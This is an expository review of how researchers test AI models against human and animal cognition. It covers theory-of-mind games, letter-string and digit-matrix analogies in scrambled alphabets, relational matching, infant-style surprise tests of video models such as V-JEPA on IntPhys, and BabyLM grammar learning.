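The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents that reasoned to different depths. A level-0 opponent does not think about the player's reasoning. A level-1 opponent predicts the player's next move and plays whatever beats it. A level-2 opponent assumes the player is predicting its moves in the same way. If it has been playing rock, it expects the player to choose paper, so it plays scissors, and the player can win with rock. The player always does best by reasoning one level deeper than the opponent.

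People played 40 rounds against each opponent, while each run of a model faced only one opponent. The researchers replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z for the models, because language models tend to favour some of the usual words.

GPT-5 scored above the human average against all three opponents. As the opponents reasoned more deeply, people's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply, but GPT-5's rose. Sohail and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning correctly against every opponent, while people did so clearly against level 0, partly against level 1, and not against level 2. These estimates are uncertain, since players who adjusted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. The strategy that best fit GPT-5's play overall also differed from the one that best fit people's, so GPT-5 may have outscored people by playing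 differently.

The comparison favoured the models, which could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving both sides the same record would have been fairer. People with a written record and more time might have narrowed the gap, especially against the level-2 opponent.

The opponents were also programs that followed fixed rules, so GPT-5 could in principle have found patterns in their moves without attributing beliefs to them. Sceptics made the same objection about chimpanzees, which might only have been following a rival's gaze. But GPT-5 chose moves that worked against opponents designed to predict it, which required more than describing what someone else believed. Earlier models had struggled to turn beliefs into actions even in simple stories.

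## Analogy problems and their altered versions

Penn and colleagues' claim that human minds differ fundamentally from animal minds rests on relational reasoning, of which analogy is the most familiar form. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people make an analogy by matching the relations in one situation with those in another. For example, an atom is like the solar system because electrons orbit a nucleus as planets orbit the sun, even though electrons and planets differ in size and material. Gentner contrasted this with "mere appearance", in which the things look alike but the relations between them differ (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*).

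In Gentner's theory, each thing in one situation should match at most one thing in the other, and people prefer to match whole systems of connected relations rather than isolated ones. People can also learn something new from an analogy. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) gives the example of an electric circuit and a subway, where electrons match passengers and a resistor matches a narrow barrier at the entrance. Someone who knows that the barrier slows the flow of people can infer that the resistor reduces the current.

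### Letter strings in two alphabets

Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying analogy-making, and he and Melanie Mitchell built computer models that solved them. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. The answer i j k e is also defensible, because it follows the rule "replace the last letter with e", but that rule is less abstract.

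English readers and language models have both memorised the alphabet. Researchers therefore scramble it and print the new order above the problem to test whether a solver understands "next letter" in general. One commonly used order starts with x y l k w b f z t n j r q and continues with a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

The table works through the same problem in both alphabets, with letters in the same positions.

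| Step | Ordinary alphabet | Scrambled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Read the example | f g h i → f g h j | b f z t → b f z n |
| Find what changed | i became j | t became n |
| Find how the two letters are related | j comes right after i | n comes right after t |
| State the rule | replace the last letter with the next one | replace the last letter with the next one |
| Apply it to the new string | u v w x → u v w y | p d i c → p d i s |

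The rule is identical, but a solver who relies on the memorised alphabet can go wrong twice in the scrambled version. In ordinary order, n comes six letters before t, so the change does not look like a step forward. A solver who guessed the rule anyway might still take d as the letter after c and answer p d i d.

In a harder version, the change skips a letter. For example, q a h v becomes q a h m, because m is two places after v in the scrambled order. By the same rule, k w b f becomes k w b t.

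### GPT-3 against students

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on several kinds of analogy problem. On letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students, and the kinds of problem that were harder for the students also tended to be harder for GPT-3. Some problems required applying a change in letters to words. For example, if a b c becomes a b d, what should "cold cool warm" become?

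The team also invented a test called digit matrices, so GPT-3 could not have been trained on it. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last cell blank. For example, if the rows are "2 3 4", "3 4 5" and "4 5 _", the answer is 6. Harder problems combine several rules. GPT-3 again scored above the average of 40 students, although the best student got every problem right.

Students clearly beat GPT-3 at finding analogies between stories. The stories, by Gentner and others, test whether the solver notices what causes what. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to try them to find out, but cannot reach them. In the analogous story, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but cannot afford them. In the decoy story, Cindy wants the records, finds that she cannot afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring.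 The same things happen in both stories about Cindy, but in the decoy her low opinion of the records comes after her disappointment.

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without direct training. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later confirmed the digit-matrix effects with Mixtral, a model that anyone can download.

### What happened when the problems changed

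*Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) scrambled the alphabet and added problems that skip a letter. GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one type of change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) was a larger study of 263 people and three OpenAI models. It moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols.

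On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar and did worst with symbols. Across all alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, which might also double every letter or reverse the string. People averaged only 36% on problems with one such complication, and they too did much worse with symbols. The evidence that people do equally well with unfamiliar alphabets therefore comes mainly from easy problems.

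People and the models also made different kinds of errors. About 39% of people's errors followed some other valid rule, such as always ending the string with e, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models more often applied a rule that did not fit the example, such as adding a letter when the example had replaced one.

Lewis and Mitchell changed the digit matrices by either replacing the digits with symbols or moving the blank from the last cell to a random one.

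| Solver | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 79% | 48% |

The symbols made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on familiar numbers. But moving the blank lowered their accuracy by over 30 percentage points, even though GPT-4 could always identify the blank's position when asked. This is probably because a missing last cell turns the puzzle into a text to continue, which these models learn to do. When the blank is elsewhere, the solver must also use the cells after it.

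For the stories, the researchers varied which of the two candidates came first. GPT-4 chose correctly 18 times out of 18 when the analogous story came first, but 13 out of 18 when it came second. People got 78% right in either order. GPT-4's overall score of 86% was higher than people's, but the order would not have affected a solver that judged only the causal structure.

The analogous story also tended to match the original sentence by sentence, which offered a shortcut to the right answer. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote it to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Both GPT-4 and people may have been using the shortcut. There were only 18 stories, so GPT-4's larger fall could be due to chance.

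### Were the models failing to count?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that scrambled alphabets test something besides analogy. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list to solve the problems, and that language models are bad at counting. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

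A version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code was about as accurate as people on scrambled letter strings, while GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right. When told not to use code, the code-running version got 22.5% right, so the code was responsible for the improvement. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped a little, but its accuracy remained well below people's.

In a preprint with the same title, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report that GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 problems wrong, though it did about as well as people. To check that it had not simply seen Hodel and West's problems online, they also tested it with a second scrambled alphabet of their own, and it did equally well.

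The preprint shows how GPT-4 solved the problem in which q a h v becomes q a h m. It ran code to look up the letters' positions, counting from zero, and got 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. It then noted in words that the last number had gone up by two, and used code again to find the letter two places after f. GPT-4 used code for the lookups and the addition, but identified the pattern and chose to apply it to the new string without code.

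Lewis and Mitchell reply that solving such problems only requires understanding what "next" means and looking at the list, not knowing that b is the sixth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter strings to avoid arithmetic. The models also seemed to understand "next", because GPT-4 could always name the letter that followed a given one in a scrambled alphabet.

This result is compatible with GPT-4's poor score on distances. A model can name the letter after t by finding t in the list and copying the next letter, but it has to compare two positions to work out that m is two places after v. Difficulty with counting is therefore a good explanation for failures on problems that skip a letter. It is a weaker explanation for failures on problems with adjacent letters, where the solver only has to notice that n follows t. Lewis and Mitchell's models fell behind people on these adjacent-letter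 problems.

Running code also changed the problem, because GPT-4 turned the letters into numbers, producing a kind of pattern that is very common in its training data. Webb and colleagues accept this, but point out that people often solve unfamiliar problems by converting them into familiar ones. That is a fair defence of the whole system's reasoning, especially as nobody told GPT-4 to make the conversion. However, it does not show that GPT-4 could recognise the relation directly in the unfamiliar order, which is what Lewis and Mitchell wanted to test.

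Counting also does not explain the other failures, because moving the blank in a digit matrix or swapping the order of two stories gives the solver nothing more to count.

### The same alphabet in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models. Each model solved 600 problems with adjacent letters and 600 that skipped a letter. The paper describes different levels of reasoning effort but no tool for running code.

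| Model | Adjacent letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

Four of the five models, all except GLM-5.3, beat the human average of 51.5% on the problems that skip a letter. That average comes from the 2025 study, in which 97 people recruited online were each paid $3 to solve six problems. Long and colleagues tested no people themselves and treat the figure only as a rough reference.

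The study also used only one scrambled alphabet, which Hodel and West had used in 2023. Those problems have been online for years, so the newer models could have trained on them, and Long and colleagues did not repeat the check with a new alphabet. The models also had different amounts of computing. GPT-5.4 dropped to 89.33% on adjacent letters when set to low effort, so the gaps between companies' models may partly reflect their settings.

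The scoring accepted only one answer per problem, which may have made some models look worse at analogy than they were. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the scrambled order, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives h a q r j.

Several models did especially badly at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. When the sequences skipped letters, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code failed all ten problems of this type, but each of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. If the newer models did the same, their low scores partly reflect a tendency to use literal rules. People often use such rules too, which lowers their scores in the same way.

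The exchange established that, without tools, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much less reliable than people on simple letter-string problems in an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-5.4's results show that this was a weakness of those models, not of language models in general, unless GPT-5.4 had memorised the answers to hundreds of problems. Even if it had, GPT-4's success with a newly made alphabet would show that a language model with a simple tool can find and transfer these rules.

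It is still unclear how GPT-3 reached its original scores. Its drop on scrambled alphabets suggests that it relied heavily on the familiar order, but it could also have had some real grasp of relations. The reply could not settle this because it tested a different model with an extra tool. The 2026 study covers only letter strings, so its high scores do not show that newer models can handle a moved blank or ignore the order of two stories.

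### Matching pairs, as animals do

Psychologists test analogy in animals and young children with a simpler task called relational match-to-sample. One example is matching identical circles with identical stars. In a version with letters, the correct match for AA is BB rather than CD, and the correct match for AB is CD rather than EE.

In early 2024, *Language Models Do Not Possess the Uniquely Human Cognitive Ability* reported that all the language models it tested, GPT-4 and several much smaller ones, had failed. The models were given instructions and two solved examples, then told after each choice whether it was right. Replacing letters with words did not help the two small models tested this way, even over 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could state the rules correctly but still chose the wrong pair.

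The paper overstates the contrast between people and animals when it says that people pass this test easily and animals consistently fail it. Chimpanzees have passed some tests of relations between relations. The paper's conclusion about language models was out of date within a year.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, used pictures of coloured shapes and made the task harder by requiring the right pair to match the sample in two ways, for instance by having the same shape but different colours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100%, GPT-4o 99% and GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, 91%. Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5 scored 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

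Campbell and colleagues suspected that the failures came from trouble keeping track of the features of several objects at once, such as which colour went with which shape. When they showed each pair in a separate picture, GPT-4V's score rose to 99%. The explanation fits Gemini less well, since its score rose only to 60%. Gemini had listed the features of every object correctly, so it could apparently see the shapes but not use them to find the matching pair.

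Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, tested whether a model prefers to match pictures by their objects or by the pattern the objects form. They showed it two sample pictures with the same made-up name, such as "XXX", and asked which of two new pictures was also an XXX. For example, both samples might show a small object, then a large one, then another small one. One new picture had the same pattern with unfamiliar objects, and the other reused objects from the samples without the pattern. Young children and apes tend to choose the familiar objects, and people shift towards the pattern as they grow up.

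GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time. Two smaller models usually chose the familiar objects, with GPT-5.4-mini picking the pattern 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 43%. When asked to think step by step, they picked the pattern 83% and 100% of the time, respectively. The smaller models could therefore find the pattern, and since neither choice is strictly wrong, their first scores show a preference more than an inability.

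Even the best models made errors on some relations. GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5% of the time when the pictures had to match by numerical equality. Smaller models also did worse when irrelevant details varied. One version of Google's Gemma 4 chose the relational match about 75% of the time with clean pictures, but only about 50% when the researchers varied the objects' exact shades and sizes, even though small objects still counted as small and red ones as red.

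## Infant surprise experiments applied to video models

Babies a few months old cannot pick a matching picture or answer a question, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In the violation-of-expectation method, a baby sees two events that are as alike as possible, except that one could not really happen. If the baby looks longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that the baby expected something else.

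In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used this method to test object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the impossible event it swung all the way over, as if the box had gone. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already seen that movement many times. Piaget had concluded that object permanence develops at eight or nine months, because younger babies don't search for a covered toy.

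Critics proposed that babies looked longer at the full swing simply because it contains more movement, which babies like to watch. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues reported that babies looked longer at the full swing for this reason, whether or not it was impossible. But Baillargeon had shown babies the same movements without a box in 1987 and found no such preference. Looking times are also ambiguous because a baby who is not yet bored may look longer at something familiar than at something new.

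Total looking time also leaves out where and when the baby looked. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which babies' looks at particular parts of a scene revealed a reaction that the total did not. Even a well-controlled result shows only that the baby noticed something unexpected, not whether the baby reasoned about the hidden box or just briefly remembered it.

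### Surprise as prediction error

For video models, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. They usually proceed as follows:

1. The model receives the first few frames of a video. A neural network called the encoder turns them into a list of numbers, which is a representation of what the frames contain.
2. A second network, the predictor, uses this list to predict the representation of the next frames.
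3. The encoder processes the real next frames, and the researchers measure how far the prediction was from the result.
4. They repeat this from later starting points and average the errors over the whole video.

In symbols, the surprise at time t is

S_t = ‖ p(f(past frames)) − g(next frames) ‖₁

Here f encodes the past frames, p makes the prediction and g encodes what came next. The bars and the small 1 mean that we subtract one list from the other, ignore minus signs and add up the differences. This total error is called "surprise", which does not imply that the model feels anything. If the prediction were (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the real representation (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), the surprise would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6. The model gets a pair of videos right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

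The pairs matter because some scenes are harder to predict than others. In one test of object permanence in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), surprise averaged about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, a difference smaller than the ordinary variation between scenes.

Models can fairly easily detect crude violations of physics in simple settings. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a model's surprise rose consistently when objects in three simulated environments suddenly jumped to a random place.

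### PLATO

In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published PLATO, a model inspired by the research on babies. They also made Physical Concepts, a set of test videos covering five principles, including solidity and continuity (objects do not pass through each other or jump from place to place). PLATO received a mask with each frame that marked which pixels belonged to which object, so it only had to learn how objects behave. It was trained on simulated videos, and after the equivalent of 28 hours, its surprise was higher for impossible events than for possible ones.

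Similar models that did not represent objects separately performed much worse. Piloto and colleagues took this as support for the view that babies also depend on dividing the world into objects. But they had given PLATO the objects already separated, so the experiment could not show whether a model could manage without that help.

### V-JEPA

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta that receives no object masks. During training, a program hides large blocks of each video, and the model learns to predict the representation of the hidden parts from the visible parts. Because it does not predict individual pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. Nobody trained it to tell possible events from impossible ones.

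V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes in which objects pass behind screens. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more principles in simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses videos of real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video as well as text, also did only slightly better than untrained networks. They took a different test, in which researchers showed them both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics.

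V-JEPA's results varied by principle. On GRASP, a smaller version scored 98% on whether unsupported objects fall, but it did not significantly beat untrained networks on solidity, collisions or constant colour. It also failed the solidity and gravity tests on InfLevel, though these require a model to remember an earlier clip and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds at a time. The researchers chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best score on each principle, so the results show what the models could do under favourable conditions.

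V-JEPA still scored over 70% on every IntPhys principle after training on only 128 hours of unique video. However, the researchers repeated the videos to keep the total amount of training the same. The model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it went through each hour about 2,000 times.

### Does core knowledge have to be built in?

Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. V-JEPA is a good test of this claim because its designers gave it a general learning method and no concept of an object.

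Even if V-JEPA passes these tests, it provides little evidence that babies learn this knowledge from experience, though it makes that more plausible. A five-month-old has probably been awake for over a thousand hours, which could be enough to learn about hidden objects, but unlike V-JEPA, a baby never sees the same hour 2,000 times. Slow learning from examples also does not easily explain why the chicks search behind a large enough screen when only a few days old.

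The 98% score also has a serious problem. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues reported in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* that IntPhys contains a shortcut. The makers of IntPhys produced many of the impossible videos by joining the start of one computer-made video to the end of another. Each original video has its own faint speckle, which differs by only one or two shades of grey out of 255. People cannot see the speckle, but it changes at the join.

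Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple program that finds the frame where two paired videos first differ and picks the video whose background changes more at that moment. The program uses no information about objects or movement, yet it got 99.8% of 6,480 pairs right. In examples from their own model, AVJ-WM, surprise rose sharply at the join and not at the impossible event. They then removed the change in speckle and tested several models on the repaired videos.

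| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, largest version | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, H version | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, L version | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, g version | 64.3% | 64.7% |

They did not retest the model that had scored 98%, so nobody knows how far its score would fall. Garrido and colleagues had checked IntPhys for simple visual cues by testing untrained networks, which scored close to 50%. But a network may react to a change in speckle only after it has learned to predict video, in which case their check would have missed this cue. The result from 128 hours of video also comes from IntPhys, so it is just as uncertain.

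After the repair, V-JEPA 2's H version still scored well above chance on continuity (83%) and object permanence (72%), but only 53% on whether objects keep their shape. V-JEPA also succeeded with hidden objects on InfLevel, which uses real films without these joins, and a smaller version scored 72% there. Models can therefore learn some intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects, but much less than the 98% score suggested.

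### IntPhys 2 and videos from a child's point of view

Some of the researchers behind the V-JEPA study had already made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video-game engine to create realistic scenes with shadows, detailed backgrounds and moving cameras. Objects stay hidden for longer than in the earlier benchmarks, sometimes because the camera turns away.

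Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. If the brick is there, the ball should bounce off it and cannot roll straight through. If there is no brick, the ball can roll straight on but cannot swerve. Because each movement is possible in only one setting, a model cannot succeed just by learning to treat swerving as impossible.

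People judged the videos correctly 96% of the time. The best predictive model, V-JEPA 2, got 57.5%, and the best multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6%. The V-JEPA model that had scored 98% on IntPhys got 54%. Each model's score is its best from several settings. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the models scored low partly because their memory is short.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on what young children see instead of on internet videos. They used 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three comparison models, including one trained on over a million hours of video, scored between 52% and 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough,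 and suggest that children also learn physics by moving around and seeing the effects of their own actions.

The experiment provides little evidence about what was missing. All four models scored close to chance, so the test was too hard to show whether one kind of video was better than another. The model also had little training. Xu and Cai estimate from its records that it processed only about 260 hours of video, less than one full pass through the recordings, while Garrido and colleagues' models had processed the equivalent of decades of video.

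Newer multimodal models do much better on IntPhys 2, though they remain far behind people. Villar-Corrales and colleagues quote scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon, from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. The answers to the main set of videos are public, so the models may have trained on some of them. If the scores are genuine, a model does not need a body to do fairly well on this test. The scores don't show that visual data alone is enough, because these models also learn from huge amounts of text.

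### Where the surprise occurs

The average error over a whole video does not show what caused it, so Xu and Cai marked where and when each impossible event became visible and compared the error there with the overall error. They tested a V-JEPA model partway through its training on video from children's head cameras.

The two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, or 28.7%. In 19 of these, the local score was wrong, and the overall score was right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. In the other 24, the local score was right, but errors elsewhere outweighed it. This model scored close to chance on both measures, so some disagreement is unsurprising. But the measures also disagreed for the model trained by Su and colleagues, which scored about 80% on continuity with the overall measure and only 54% with the local one.

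The possible video can also produce more prediction error than the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this may happen when an object is moving in the possible video but absent from the impossible one, because an empty scene is easier to predict. A missing object can therefore surprise a baby but lower a model's prediction error.

### A ball that goes out of sight

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts in the place where a hidden object should be. Their test has four steps:

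1. A program draws a ball moving in a straight line. At a chosen moment, the researchers hide the strip of the picture that the ball is moving through and leave the rest visible.
2. The predictor fills in the representation of the hidden strip at intervals of 0.27 seconds.
3. The researchers make two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball keeps going and one in which it vanishes. The versions differ only inside the strip.
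4. The encoder processes both versions, and the researchers check which one is closer to the prediction.

They repeated this with 60 scenes and counted the ball as "present" if the prediction was closer to the version that contained it. The H version of V-JEPA 2, which scored 84.2% on IntPhys in their tests, predicted that the ball was present in 92% of scenes at the first hidden step. This fell to 0% at the next step, 0.27 seconds later, and stayed at or below 18% after that. A smaller and a larger version behaved similarly.

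The model did better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared, but it predicted that the ball was present in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the representation of the last visible frame, which involves no prediction, would have scored about 97%.

The encoder's output contained the information, since a simple classifier that Xie and Alanwar trained on it could always detect whether a ball was there. In another test, a box closed over the ball and carried it away. Over the next 3.5 seconds, the classifier detected whether the ball was inside from the representation of the closed box, with 91% to 100% accuracy. But when they applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed, it detected the ball in only 2% of scenes.

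This shows that the predictor had access to the information but made little use of it. The encoder does not necessarily remember hidden objects as a baby might, because it processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball was visible.

The 0.3-second limit also depends on how much of the scene the researchers hide. During training, V-JEPA 2 sees only about a tenth of each video. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of the rest of the scene too, the H version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two versions did not improve. The model may usually fill a gap by copying what is next to it at the same moment, and use the past only when it can see little else. Even in the original test, a faint trace of the ball remained in the prediction, but it was too weak for the prediction to match the version with the ball more closely.

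### Higher scores without object permanence

Xie and Alanwar then briefly trained the predictor further on simple drawn scenes of balls going into boxes. Afterwards it always predicted that the ball was still in the box, and its IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. On their own, these results would suggest that the score rose because the model had learned object permanence.

They tested this by training other copies without the special practice on boxes. In one set of scenes objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random place in each frame.

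| Extra training | IntPhys score | Moving ball still predicted after 1.07 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% |

The copy trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well on IntPhys as the one trained on moving objects, but it usually lost track of the moving ball. None of these three copies reliably kept track of a ball in a closed box, yet two of them scored as high on IntPhys as the copy that did. Even training on scenes in which no object stayed in place raised the score by 4.5 points. The three copies' ranking also changed when the researchers calculated surprise differently. A higher IntPhys score was therefore poor evidence that a model had gained object permanence. These tests used the original videos, so the change in speckle may be part of the reason.

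The high scores on hidden balls may not carry over to real video, because the test scenes were very simple and the researchers trained the copies on drawings from the same program. After a real hand closed over a coin, the encoder's output barely showed whether the coin was there. When the researchers trained only the predictor on such scenes, it learned to predict that a hand that had once held a coin still held it, even if someone had removed the coin before the hand closed.

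Researchers also tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of magic tricks, which show apparently impossible events. The model's surprise followed the amount of movement in the video and did not rise at the moments people had rated as surprising.

Video-generating models have similar gaps. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1 generates video by predicting one piece at a time. Bordes and colleagues found that it scored 85% on IntPhys but 49% on IntPhys 2. Xie and Alanwar hid a ball in a box and measured the probability Cosmos assigned to the ball being there when the box opened. This probability was higher than in a control scene in 87% of cases when the box had stayed still for about two seconds, but in only 23% when the box had moved.

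Whether Cosmos seemed to remember the ball in the moving box depended on the control. When the researchers compared the moving box with one that had never held a ball, Cosmos seemed to remember the ball in 93% of cases. But a model might predict a ball just because it had recently seen one. In a better control, a ball rolled out of the picture as the box closed, so the model had seen a ball that was not in the box. With this control, Cosmos no longer seemed to remember the ball in the moving box.

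### What babies expect of other people

Babies also have expectations about what others will do. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested these expectations in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, using the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. They showed 11-month-olds and neural networks the same animations of simple shapes moving as if they had goals.

In one task, a shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. Babies expected the shape to go to the same object rather than the same place. In another, a shape repeatedly goes around a barrier to reach its goal, and then the barrier disappears. Babies expected the shape to take the efficient route, straight to the goal. The networks had trained on many similar animations, but their prediction errors did not match the babies' expectations.

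A model with more built-in knowledge did much better. In 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave a model the assumptions that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently, and had it infer each agent's particular goal. It got nearly everything right on most of the benchmark's tasks. Such assumptions are therefore enough for these tasks, which is unsurprising because the tasks test for exactly those assumptions. The result does not rule out that a network could learn them, especially since the networks that failed were small by current standards.

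### Combining sight and sound

In their November 2026 paper, Villar-Corrales and colleagues also introduced IntPhys-X, which requires a model to combine information from video and sound. In the simpler tasks, the model matches a sound to one of two videos, or a video to one of two sounds. For example, it might have to tell whether a drummer hit the drum two or three times. People averaged 94.8% on these tasks. The team's own model, JEP-AV, averaged 65.5%, and Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3%.

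Some of this gap may arise because several of the models process only a few frames per second. When people saw only 2 frames per second, their accuracy at judging whether artificial sounds and pictures were in sync fell from 95% to 72%. But they still judged an object's size from its sound correctly 87% of the time, compared with 66% for Gemini.

The hardest task resembles the street game in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups and moves the cups around. The model first learns which sound goes with which movement. It then hears a series of sounds and has to choose the picture that shows where the ball ended up. People got 84% right, Gemini got 51%, and no model did better than chance.

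## Training experiments: what can be learned without built-in knowledge

The tests described so far mostly measured what a finished model could do. In a training experiment, researchers decide what the learner starts with and what data it gets, then train it and see which abilities appear. If an ability appears, the learner did not need anything the researchers left out. Garrido and colleagues reasoned this way about core knowledge when they trained V-JEPA on 128 hours of video. The main claim such experiments test, though, is that children could not learn grammar from the speech they hear unless some of its structure were innate.

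### The learnability argument

Suppose a child has noticed that "The dog is hungry" becomes the question "Is the dog hungry?" Two rules fit this example. One moves the first "is" in the sentence to the front, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Children end up with the second rule, although they rarely hear the sentences that would show that the first is wrong.

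Noam Chomsky built a general argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, on cases like this. As *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) summarises it, what a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules. Chomsky concluded that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints specific to language that rules out most of these grammars in advance.

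Language models learn grammar without such constraints, but from far more words than a child hears. Bazin and colleagues cite estimates that children handle syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Training a model on a trillion words uses 20,000 times as many.

### BabyLM: training on as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, removes most of that advantage. Teams compete to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score close to 90%.

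The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. A learner with no built-in grammar can therefore learn a good deal of English syntax from a realistic number of words.

But models do much worse on the constructions that the learnability argument is about. GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often retrain from scratch, scored only 65% on a test of these constructions after training on 10 million words. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Other models, trained on nearly 10 million words of conversations with children, also failed to prefer the main-clause rule.

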